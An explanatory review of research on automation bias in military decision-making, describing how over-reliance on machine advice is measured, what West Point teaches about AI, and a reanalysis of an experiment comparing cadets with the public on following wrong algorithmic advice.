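# Whether officer training reduces over-reliance on machine advice

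## Over-reliance on machine advice and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can arise wherever people make decisions using recommendations from software, including in cockpits, hospital wards, hiring offices and now military headquarters, where decision-support systems help staff to identify targets and sort sensor data. These systems recommend an answer or action, which a person may accept or reject. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare and concluded that most studies show better overall performance with such systems, though people often fail to recognise the new errors that the systems can introduce.

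Armed forces spend years educating the people who will make their decisions, which gives them an unusual opportunity to reduce those errors. A commissioning programme (the academy, university or officer-school course that ends in a first appointment as an officer) might produce officers who handle machine advice better than civilians of the same age. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, report an experiment in which cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point followed wrong algorithmic advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public. It is much harder to establish whether their training caused the difference and, if so, which part of it did. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as over-reliance.

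### The terms

The concept of over-reliance on machine advice came out of cockpit research in the 1990s. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, already discussed countermeasures. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied pilots flying with computerised displays and described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the machine's output replaces the checking they would otherwise have done.

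Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* concerns teachers who see an AI detector's percentage, sometimes low (7%) and sometimes high (87%), before they judge an essay. If the detector shows 87% for an essay the pupil wrote alone and the teacher judges it to be machine-written, that is a commission error. If it shows 7% for an essay a chatbot wrote and the teacher therefore passes over an odd change of style, that is an omission error.

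Over-reliance can substantially increase errors, both when software gives wrong advice and when it fails to flag a problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared participants who prescribed with and without software alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than with no software.

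Complacency is a related idea that concerns monitoring more than deciding. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions require that a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than the situation warrants, and performs worse as a result. Complacency becomes more likely as the machine becomes more reliable. A complacent operator may never weigh a piece of advice because they have stopped checking the system.

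The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and trusted their own mistaken judgement.

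Calibrated reliance, which lies between these failings, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. It differs from general suspicion of machines because sometimes the right choice is not to intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it by hand makes a crash more likely.

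These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance and warns that people's stated trust in a system does not necessarily show whether they rely on it appropriately. A soldier can claim to distrust a system and still follow its wrong advice, or think highly of it and still overrule it when it is wrong.

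### First answer, advice, final answer

In the usual test, a person first gives an answer to a case. A system then offers a recommendation, which the experimenter has arranged to be right in some cases and wrong in others. The person can then keep the first answer or change it. Changing it to match the advice is called switching. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies had people decide first and revise afterwards. Without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or matched what the person already thought. The test captures only commission errors, because the system always gives a recommendation.

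Suppose a person and a machine each judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the advice |
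| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance |

Three quantities summarise the table, all of them counted over disagreements only. P stands for the proportion of cases, and the vertical bar means "given that":

- Over-reliance = P(switch | own answer right, advice wrong)
- Under-reliance = P(stay | own answer wrong, advice right)
- Discrimination = P(switch | advice right) − P(switch | advice wrong)

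Discrimination is therefore 1 minus over-reliance minus under-reliance. It equals 1 for someone who switches exactly when the advice is right, and 0 for someone whose switching is unrelated to whether the advice is right. Many papers instead report 1 minus each type of error. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives "relative AI reliance", which is 1 minus under-reliance, and "relative self-reliance", which is 1 minus over-reliance.

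Under-reliance in this sense is broader than algorithm aversion, because a person who keeps a wrong first answer may distrust the machine or may just feel sure of the answer. To isolate a dislike of algorithms, an experimenter has to give participants the same advice but tell some that it came from a human and others that it came from a machine. This comparison also shows whether people over-rely on machine advice in particular or on advice of any kind.

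The restriction to disagreements matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first answer and the advice were the same. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in about ten of their studies, includes such cases. It counts people as over-relying when they answer wrongly, hear the machine agree and keep their answer, although the advice changed nothing.

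Dividing by all trials also mixes up reliance with skill at the task. Two people might each have an over-reliance of 20%, while one gets 90% of first answers right and the other 60%. If the advice is wrong in 50 of 100 trials, the better observer disagrees with it in 45 of those 50 and switches to the machine's answer in 9 of them, while the weaker one disagrees in 30 and switches in 6. As shares of all trials, that is 9% against 6%, so the better observer looks more prone to automation bias. Under-reliance is distorted in the other direction, because someone who is seldom wrong at first has few chances to reject advice that would have helped.

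This literature has no single definition of "excessive" reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three standards. Reliance may count as excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is accurate, when they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, or when wrong advice leads them to abandon right answers more often than right advice leads them to abandon wrong ones. In a two-choice task, when only disagreements are counted, the third standard is the same as negative discrimination. A person whose reliance is not excessive by any of these standards could still make many commission errors.

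### Caution and discrimination

A low rate of over-reliance can come from two different habits. Two hypothetical analysts, Ortiz and Lund, each disagree with a machine 100 times. The machine is right in 50 of these cases and wrong in 50. Ortiz switches to the machine's answer in 20% of the disagreements and Lund in 10%, and neither can tell good advice from bad.

When the advice is wrong, Ortiz switches in 10 cases out of 50 and Lund in 5. Their over-reliance is 20% and 10%, so Lund could fairly be described as having half the automation bias. When the advice is right, Ortiz ignores it in 40 cases out of 50 and Lund in 45, so their under-reliance is 80% and 90%. Discrimination is zero for both, and each finishes with 50 right answers. Lund has no better judgement than Ortiz and just switches less often. The gap is ten percentage points on both measures, but Lund's over-reliance is half of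 Ortiz's while Lund's under-reliance is only one eighth higher, so a reader who sees only the relative change in over-reliance will be misled.

If the machine is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements, Lund's caution becomes a disadvantage. Lund gets 34 right answers and Ortiz gets 38, while someone who always switched to the machine's answer would get 70.

Another person in the example, Sato, switches in 10% of the cases where the advice is wrong and 60% of the cases where it is right. Sato's over-reliance is therefore the same as Lund's, but Sato's discrimination is 50 points, and Sato gets 75 answers right in the evenly split set. Sato and Lund would be indistinguishable in an experiment that reported only how often people followed wrong advice.

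The overall rate at which people follow advice also does not show whether they over-rely on it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the system only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

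Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give the distinction a formal basis. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks the better recommendation in each case. To split the shortfall, they calculate the best score anyone could reach while siding with the machine exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the ideal score and this one is the loss from relying too much or too little. The rest of the shortfall, which they call discrimination loss, comes from siding with the machine in the wrong cases.

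Their method also addresses a weakness in the simple difference given above, which is that people who rarely switch cannot score highly, however good their judgement. If the advice is right half the time, someone who switches in 10% of disagreements can reach a discrimination of at most 20 points, even if they switch only when the advice is right. In a very cautious group, low discrimination is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, and low over-reliance is weak evidence of good judgement.

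Experiments do find people becoming more or less willing to follow advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. When the display showed that the two assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more but were no better at catching errors. Agreement carried no information, because the researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases raised people's acceptance of right advice compared with explanations based on features, and lowered their resistance to wrong advice compared with no explanation.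 The estimates were imprecise, but the pattern is that people rejected less right advice and accepted more wrong advice. Training that teaches people to reject advice could have the opposite effect, making them accept less wrong advice but also reject more right advice.

### What would credit training with a difference

Showing that training reduces over-reliance requires at least a comparison group, because a low error rate among trained people is hard to interpret without the rate among untrained people. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that few studies had reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

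The comparison also has to rule out differences that existed before the training. Academies select their students, who may already have been more careful or better at the task when they arrived. The same problem arises in a study that *Augmentation or erosion* describes, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience may well explain the smaller drop, but it was not randomly assigned, and radiologists who stay in the profession for decades may differ from beginners in other ways.

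Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who receives the training. Armies won't assign academy places at random, but an instructor can do so for a short course. *Check the box!* mentions a similar flight-simulator study, in which participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. The alternative is to test the same people before and after training. This controls for whatever was fixed about them from the start, but it still requires an untrained group tested on the same dates, because over several years people grow older and AI tools spread through ordinary life, and people tend to do better the second time they take any test.

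A test of over-reliance needs a task whose answer both the participant and the experimenter can check. If a picture is too blurred to read and the system is usually right, following its advice is sensible, and an occasional mistake is bad luck rather than over-reliance. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds of their experiment, where participants had enough visual information to verify the advice. Results may also depend on who is tested. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, often recruited online, and results from people pricing cars or judging short texts may not carry over to officers under pressure.

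Even a perfect trial of a whole commissioning programme could not separate the effects of its components. Cadets learn about AI, may practise with systems that fail, answer to superiors for their decisions, and expect to use such tools in combat. To find out which of these matters, researchers would need to vary one while holding the others constant, and each time measure under-reliance and discrimination as well as over-reliance.

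## What officer-commissioning programmes teach, and how it is supposed to help

Cadets at West Point spend 47 months earning a bachelor's degree and a commission as second lieutenants in the US Army. AI takes up a small part of that time. Every cadet must pass 24 core academic courses and complete a major of at least 13 further courses, and those who do not major in engineering also take a three-course engineering sequence. A three-credit course is planned as 120 hours of work, usually 40 in class and 80 of preparation. The core courses that deal with AI also cover computing, cyber operations or philosophy, so cadets spend fewer than 120 hours on AI in each.

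The courses have changed quickly. *Embracing the Future* (Grazier, 2025), an article for West Point's alumni association, describes them as they were in early 2025. West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer version, and its *GY29 Redbook Appendix A* (2025) lists an optional AI sequence that starts with the Class of 2028. The dates matter because Kahn and colleagues tested their cadets in May 2025. They recruited from the compulsory international relations course, which cadets normally take in their third year, so most participants had probably taken first-year computing in 2022–23.

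| Course or activity | Who takes it | What it covers on AI |
|---|---|---|
| CY105, computing fundamentals | All cadets, usually in the first year (as of early 2025) | Strengths and weaknesses of AI, and its social, ethical and military effects; since spring 2024, a project made with generative AI |
| AI105, computing, cyberspace and AI | All first-year cadets from the Class of 2029, who arrived in 2025 | Using AI in military operations; legal, ethical and security questions |
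| CY305, cyber and emerging technology | Third- or fourth-year cadets whose major does not already meet the cyber requirement | Basics of machine learning; projects with generative AI |
| PY201, philosophy | All cadets, usually in the second year | A lab on the ethics of autonomous weapons |
| AI300, AI350 and AI450 | Non-engineering majors who choose this sequence, from the Class of 2028 | Programming, data engineering, building AI models |
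| AI minor | Cadets who choose it | Machine learning, neural networks, fairness, working with machines |

### Technology, decision-making and responsible use

According to Kahn and colleagues, one reason to expect this education to help is that even cadets who study English or politics learn about military technology, the principles of decision-making and the responsible use of new tools.

The technology courses mostly teach cadets to get good work out of AI. Grazier reports that in spring 2024 the CY105 instructors replaced a programming project with one in which cadets had to make something that neither they nor the AI could have made alone. One cadet had the software compose and play half of a cello duet, and another used it to program a rat-hunting robot. West Point similarly describes CY305 as a course in which generative AI speeds up work and opens computing to people who could not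 previously do it. Cadets encounter AI errors in such projects, and some are obvious, such as a program that doesn't run. But Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false answers. Cadets may become good at fixing obvious failures while getting little practice at noticing these false answers.

The optional courses address over-reliance more directly. Cadets in AI450 build models that make predictions, and testing a model on new data shows how often it is wrong. Grazier also describes work at West Point's Robotics Research Center on target-recognition algorithms and on camouflage that defeats computer vision. Those projects could teach cadets how a machine misidentifies an aircraft, but only the cadets who choose them will learn this.

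West Point spreads its teaching on decision-making over the whole degree. The core curriculum includes statistics, psychology, military leadership, law and a final-year course called Officership, and the programme's academic goals include asking relevant questions and analysing data to support decisions. All cadets also go through Cadet Basic Training and take military classes such as Introduction to Warfighting. Very little of this is about machines, and a civilian student could learn the statistics and psychology elsewhere. Whether it helps depends on whether cadets apply it to machine advice. A cadet who has learned to question an intelligence report might question an algorithm in the same way, or might assume that an algorithm doesn't need questioning.

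Responsible-use instruction deals mainly with ethics and law. In the PY201 lab, cadets consider weapons that use AI to make targeting decisions. In 2026 a group of cadets worked with a company, Perceptronics Solutions, on software that takes commanders through scenarios involving autonomous weapons. West Point reports that the group based the software on their own "Theory of Moral Agency", an account of what a commander must know and be able to do to make effective, ethical and legal decisions. This was a project for a few cadets, not a core course. It also addresses a somewhat different question from over-reliance, since an officer can reason well about who is responsible for a strike and still accept a machine's wrong identification of the target.

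West Point also devoted the 2024–25 academic year to the theme "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits "this and other efforts" with the cadets' results. But West Point's *Annual Intellectual Theme* describes a programme of podcasts, fireside chats and similar events, with Elon Musk at the opening and the retired general H.R. McMaster among the later guests. Such talks seem unlikely to change how someone responds to a wrong recommendation, and cadets may have attended few of them. The 2025–26 theme was about the Indo-Pacific.

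### Justified confidence

Kahn and colleagues write that West Point trains cadets for "justified confidence", which means that a person's expectation of a system's accuracy matches its actual accuracy. This is close to calibrated reliance but easier to achieve. A cadet who knows that a system is right 80% of the time has justified confidence in it, but may still not know which of its recommendations are wrong.

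They cite two sources for the aim. One is West Point's page on AI. Its current version refers to critical thinking and responsible use but doesn't contain the phrases "justified confidence" or "automation bias". The other is *How Our West Point Cadets Used Experimental AI* (Hill, 2024), an essay by the head of a University of Southern California institute that develops AI for the military. It describes cadets who used the institute's specialised language models that summer and found them useful. A summer placement reaches few cadets, and Hill has an interest in the models' success. Neither West Point's page nor Grazier's article mentions a test of whether cadets reject wrong machine advice. One priority of West Point's AI Task Force, which has members from every academic department, is to define what cadets should know about AI by graduation.

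### Beyond West Point

The US Army also commissions officers through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) at civilian universities and through Officer Candidate School, and their students follow other curricula. Michael Horowitz, one of the experiment's authors and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

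By contrast, cadets on a Hungarian course have to deal with unreliable machine advice. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes a military ethics course at the Ludovika University of Public Service in which officer cadets spend a semester using a simulation called Major Plato. A language model generates the story and a staff of subordinates, who sometimes only appear to help. The cadets decide, see the consequences or hear counterarguments, and decide again. An instructor then questions them about their reasons.

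The article discusses automation bias by name, including commission and omission errors. It recommends that designers display uncertainty and alternative answers, and that instructors grade cadets on their reasons rather than on whether their decisions agree with the AI. Its evidence is qualitative, drawn from game records, cadets' justifications and instructors' notes, and it gives no count of how often cadets accepted bad advice. One danger it identifies in this kind of practice is that cadets often settled quickly on stock terms such as "proportionality" that did not suit the situation, apparently because the system seemed to reward them. Some later developed fuller reasoning, and several referred to the simulation when they explained decisions in field exercises.

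### What official texts ask of training

Governments have already endorsed training as a remedy for automation bias. The best-known text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 statement that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The provision quoted by Kahn and colleagues says that states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand the capabilities and limitations of "those systems", so that they can make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It doesn't specify training hours or require a test. It also concerns the particular systems people will use, and cadets don't yet know which ones they will use. General AI literacy can therefore meet only part of the requirement, and courses after commissioning have to cover the rest.

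The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 includes a directive to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This directive is broader than the Declaration's provision, because a redesigned display or a compulsory second opinion could satisfy it, as could a training course.

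The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is one of the US policies that Kahn and colleagues cite as ensuring human oversight of the use of force. The cadets who built the training software started from the same requirement, that a commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase doesn't specify how much an officer must know about a system for that judgement to be useful. The department's 2020 AI Education Strategy divides personnel into six groups by what they do with AI, from those who lead its adoption to those who use it, so that each group can learn what its work requires. By May 2026, Defense One reports, Pentagon leaders were pushing for broader use of AI tools.

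Education alone may be too narrow a remedy. Yee-Kuang Heng argues this in an article on AI advice to political leaders and their advisers when they decide whether to go to war. Heng wants governments to teach AI literacy, but also to assign someone to challenge assumptions and to maintain institutional safeguards such as internal audit trails. The argument applies to junior officers too, because a lieutenant who has learned to doubt a recommendation still needs a headquarters where raising doubts is normal, and no commissioning programme can guarantee that.

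### How the training might work

Kahn and colleagues leave open how education might reduce over-reliance. Their reasons for expecting cadets to do well, and the wider research on automation bias, suggest four routes. The routes would produce different patterns of error, so researchers could in principle tell them apart.

Knowledge of AI's limits is the most obvious candidate. Someone who knows that an image classifier can fail when part of a wing is hidden has a reason to doubt it in that case. If such knowledge is what protects cadets, people who know more about AI should over-rely less whether or not they are cadets, and the difference between cadets and civilians should shrink when researchers compare people with equal knowledge. The difference should also be smaller when the same advice comes from a human analyst. Vaguer knowledge, such as knowing only that AI makes mistakes, would lead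 people to reject right and wrong advice alike. More teaching may not always help. Kahn and colleagues draw on earlier research by Horowitz and Kahn that found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. A short course might therefore increase over-reliance, even if a longer one would reduce it.

Training might instead give officers a habit of checking the evidence before accepting any answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective design measures against automation bias encourage users to verify the machine's output independently. Checking should help officers tell right advice from wrong. It should work on human advice too, but not when the evidence is hidden or time runs out. A habit of checking recommendations would do little to reduce omission errors, because a system that misses a problem gives the officer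 no recommendation to check. Reducing those errors would take practice with systems that fail silently.

Skill at the task could produce the same result without any teaching about AI. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and a machine with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is:

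q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If the machine is right 80% of the time and the person 60%, the machine is right in 73% of their disagreements. If the person is right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 31%. Without other information, the less accurate person should usually switch to the machine's answer and the more accurate one should usually keep their own, even if both have the same attitude to machines. If accuracy explains cadets' advantage, the advantage should disappear when researchers compare them with equally skilled civilians, or when everyone faces an unfamiliar task. It should also be just as large when the advice comes from a human.

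The last way these programmes could help is through cadets' motivation. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets have a strong incentive to learn to use AI tools properly because they can expect to need them as officers in life-or-death situations. If so, cadets should take more care than civilians even in their first year, before most of the teaching, and the effect should be stronger among those who expect to use AI most. *How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce*, from the American think tank SCSP, estimates that current AI could heavily affect about 47% of an intelligence officer's daily work but only 25% of an infantry officer's in peacetime, rising to 33% in war. The infantry estimates come from very small samples (11 people for peacetime and 8 for wartime), so they are at best a rough guide to which cadets have most reason to care. Extra effort would help only in cases where a careful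 person can find the right answer.

Kahn and colleagues also predict that cadets will show less algorithm aversion than the public. They reason that military training encourages people to rely on decision-support systems, so cadets will either trust the machine too much or use it as intended, and neither group will reject good advice. This leaves out cadets who, like Lund in the earlier example, have only become more cautious. It also assumes that people with high automation bias can't have high aversion, but someone who switches to the machine's answer at random in half of all disagreements does badly on both measures. Training should reduce aversion only if it helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them follow advice more often in general.

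### Why officers might over-rely more

Kahn and colleagues also set out good reasons to expect the opposite, as a rival hypothesis. The most pressing is speed. They report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven Smart System, matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with only twenty people instead of more than two thousand. When so few people handle so much output, each recommendation is likely to get less scrutiny, and officers may accept known errors in order to act first. If speed is the main cause, over-reliance should rise as officers have less time for each decision, and training that depends on careful checking should lose much of its effect.

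Awareness of one's own limits could have a similar effect. Officers learn how badly people perform when they are tired or overloaded, and a machine said to be more accurate may then seem the safer choice. Under the formula above, an observer who is right 90% of the time but believes the figure to be 60% will defer to the 80% machine in most disagreements, and will usually be wrong to do so. Over-reliance should therefore be worst among people who underestimate their own ability, and training that taught humility without accurate feedback could increase it.

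Kahn and colleagues also suggest that the average officer may know too little about AI to understand its risks. This is compatible with the view that understanding AI reduces over-reliance. The disagreement is about how much officers know and whether a few core courses teach them enough. It matters most for officers commissioned before those courses existed, which is partly why Kahn and colleagues recommend testing mid- and late-career officers.

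## The West Point experiment and its results

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested these rival expectations by asking cadets to identify aircraft with the help of advice that was often wrong. They set out three hypotheses, of which the first two contradict each other:

- H1: cadets show more automation bias than comparable members of the public.
- H2: cadets show less automation bias than the public.
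- H3: cadets show less algorithm aversion than comparable members of the public.

The results support H2, and the cadets' advantage remained after statistical adjustment. The evidence on H3 is hard to interpret because the published rate of algorithm aversion appears to include people who agreed with the machine from the start.

### The cadets and the public

The director of West Point's international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered them bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The survey was completed by 236 cadets (44.6%), in a median time of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues regard them as representative because every cadet takes the course, whatever their major. But the cadets who completed the survey may have been more conscientious or more interested in the subject than those who did not.

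The comparison group had done the same task three years earlier. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The polling company YouGov ran it in the United States and Russia, and Delta Poll ran it elsewhere. To get a group similar to the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

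This made the groups similar in age and level of education but not in much else.

| | Cadets (236) | Public (702) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Knowledge of AI (index from 0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge, familiarity and experience combined (index from 0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
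| Trust in AI (index from 0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The cadets' practice scores were much higher than the public's 52%, which is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. The gap is surprising given why Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification. They picked it partly because fairly junior military personnel might do it with a decision aid, and they saw no reason to assume that the public would differ from the people who would do it in a real national security situation.

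### One round, step by step

Participants first learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five unobscured pictures with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they had been right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder.

In a test round, the participant had 10 or 7 seconds to judge whether an aircraft with partly hidden features was "friendly" or "enemy". In the more difficult rounds, one feature could be hidden completely. After answering, the participant received a message with the identification made by a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or still going through it. After a reminder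 of their first answer, the participant gave a final one. Kahn and colleagues counted a switch whenever the two answers differed.

They call the two descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but the message gave neither an accuracy rate nor the adviser's confidence about that particular aircraft. Chance decided whether the advice would be right, and no working AI system examined the pictures. Combining the adviser, the description and the correctness of the advice gives eight conditions, and a round with no advice makes nine.

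| Condition | Adviser | Description | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human analyst | Still in testing | Right |
| 2 | Human analyst | Well tested | Right |
| 3 | AI algorithm | Still in testing | Right |
| 4 | AI algorithm | Well tested | Right |
| 5 | Human analyst | Still in testing | Wrong |
| 6 | Human analyst | Well tested | Wrong |
| 7 | AI algorithm | Still in testing | Wrong |
| 8 | AI algorithm | Well tested | Wrong |
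| 9 | None | None | None |

In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final. The conditions came up about equally often. Cadets received AI advice in 44% of their rounds, and members of the public received it in 45%.

This design made the advice worthless on average. If an adviser is right half the time in a two-choice task, a person who is right 77% of the time will also be right in 77% of their disagreements with it. Switching at random would make that person less accurate, but would make no difference to someone who is guessing. Reluctance to switch therefore helped anyone who could do the task. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to observe many errors, but armed forces would be unlikely to buy a system that was right half the time. With a better system, the same reluctance could make a cadet miss right answers, as it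 did for Lund in the earlier example.

### How often people followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). If the two groups were alike and every round were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

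The rounds were not independent, because each person contributed several and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A second analysis accounts for this with a logistic regression on 870 rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice. It estimates how the odds of an error differ between the groups, holding constant trust in AI, AI background, practice accuracy, age and sex.

The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of the public's. The model predicts that a cadet follows wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and a member of the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). Being a cadet was the only one of the six characteristics with a statistically significant relationship to errors. Its coefficient is about two and a half times its standard error, which is weaker evidence than the first test gave. The 236 cadets also made only 20 of these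 errors in total, so a few more or fewer careless participants would have noticeably changed their error rate.

### Why 3.9% became 8.3%

The model's error rates are about twice the raw ones for both groups. The main reason appears to be that the raw percentages use the wrong denominator for measuring how often people follow wrong advice. Statistical adjustment explains less of the difference.

The published totals, 516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public, seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong and whether or not the participant already agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and if 44% of those had AI advice, that makes about 519. For the public, 45% of 3,510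 rounds is about 1,580. Both results are close to the published totals, but this explanation is still an inference from the arithmetic, and the recalculated figures below depend on it.

Since chance decided whether the advice was right, about half of these rounds should have had wrong advice and half right advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | 516 | 1,592 |
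| Rounds with wrong advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Published count of automation bias | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of wrong-advice rounds | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Rounds with right advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Published count of algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of right-advice rounds | 88.8% | 90.2% |

The recalculated error rates, 7.8% and 18.0%, are very close to the regression's 8.3% and 18.2%, which is good support for the inference because the regression used only rounds with wrong advice. Cadets who received wrong AI advice in an easier round followed it about one time in 13, and the public did so more than one time in six. Both rates roughly double, so the comparison between the groups barely changes, but about 8% is the right figure for how often a cadet follows wrong machine advice.

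Over-reliance, as defined earlier, counts only people whose first answer was right, so even these rates do not quite measure it. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice, cadets would have been right at first in about 199 of the 258 wrong-advice rounds, and the public in about 414 of 796. Over-reliance would then be roughly 10% for cadets and 35% for the public.

These estimates are rough because time pressure and hidden features may have made first answers worse than during practice, or people may have improved as they went on. Still, if the public were also less accurate in the test rounds, they had fewer right answers to abandon on the AI's advice, and the published percentages understate the gap.

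### The finding of equal aversion

The published rates of algorithm aversion are almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues treat this as evidence against H3 and conclude that whatever makes cadets less susceptible to wrong advice does not seem to make them less reluctant to follow right advice. If that were true, it would be an important limit on what officer training achieves.

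The recalculation casts doubt on it. If the aversion counts came from right-advice rounds alone, people "rejected" right advice in about 90% of them. These can't all be real rejections, because a machine that is right in a two-choice task contradicts only the people whose first answer was wrong. For 229 of 258 rounds to be real rejections, cadets would have had to be wrong at first in at least 89% of them. They were right 77% of the time in practice, and random guessing would be right half the time.

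The way Kahn and colleagues defined the outcomes probably explains the figure. They define following the advice as switching to match it, and they classify people who do not follow correct advice as averse. A participant who already agrees with the AI cannot switch to match it. In an example screen in their appendix, the participant has called an aircraft friendly, and a human analyst agrees. If the adviser had been an AI and the aircraft really was friendly, a participant who kept that answer would apparently have counted as averse to algorithms.

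The measure therefore mixes people who ignored good advice with people who didn't need it, and the second group is larger among cadets because their first answers were probably better. Imagine 100 right-advice rounds for each group, with first answers as accurate as in practice:

| In 100 rounds with right advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, keep their answer | 77 | 52 |
| Wrong at first, switch | 12 | 10 |
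| Wrong at first, keep their answer | 11 | 38 |
| "Aversion" if everyone who keeps an answer counts | 88% | 90% |
| Under-reliance, counting only people wrong at first | 48% | 79% |

In this example, cadets are much better at accepting correct advice, but the two groups have almost the same "aversion" score. The numbers of people switching are invented, though they roughly fit the published counts.

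The cadets could easily have received right advice in 240 rounds by chance, instead of 258. With 229 of those rounds classified as aversion, they would have switched in only 11. They would have been wrong at first in about 55 rounds and kept the wrong answer in 44 of them, so their under-reliance would be 80%, much the same as the public's in the example. Because so few people switched, small changes in the assumed number of rounds greatly change the estimate of under-reliance. The published aversion rates are therefore compatible both with cadets being far more willing than the public to accept right advice and with their being no more willing.

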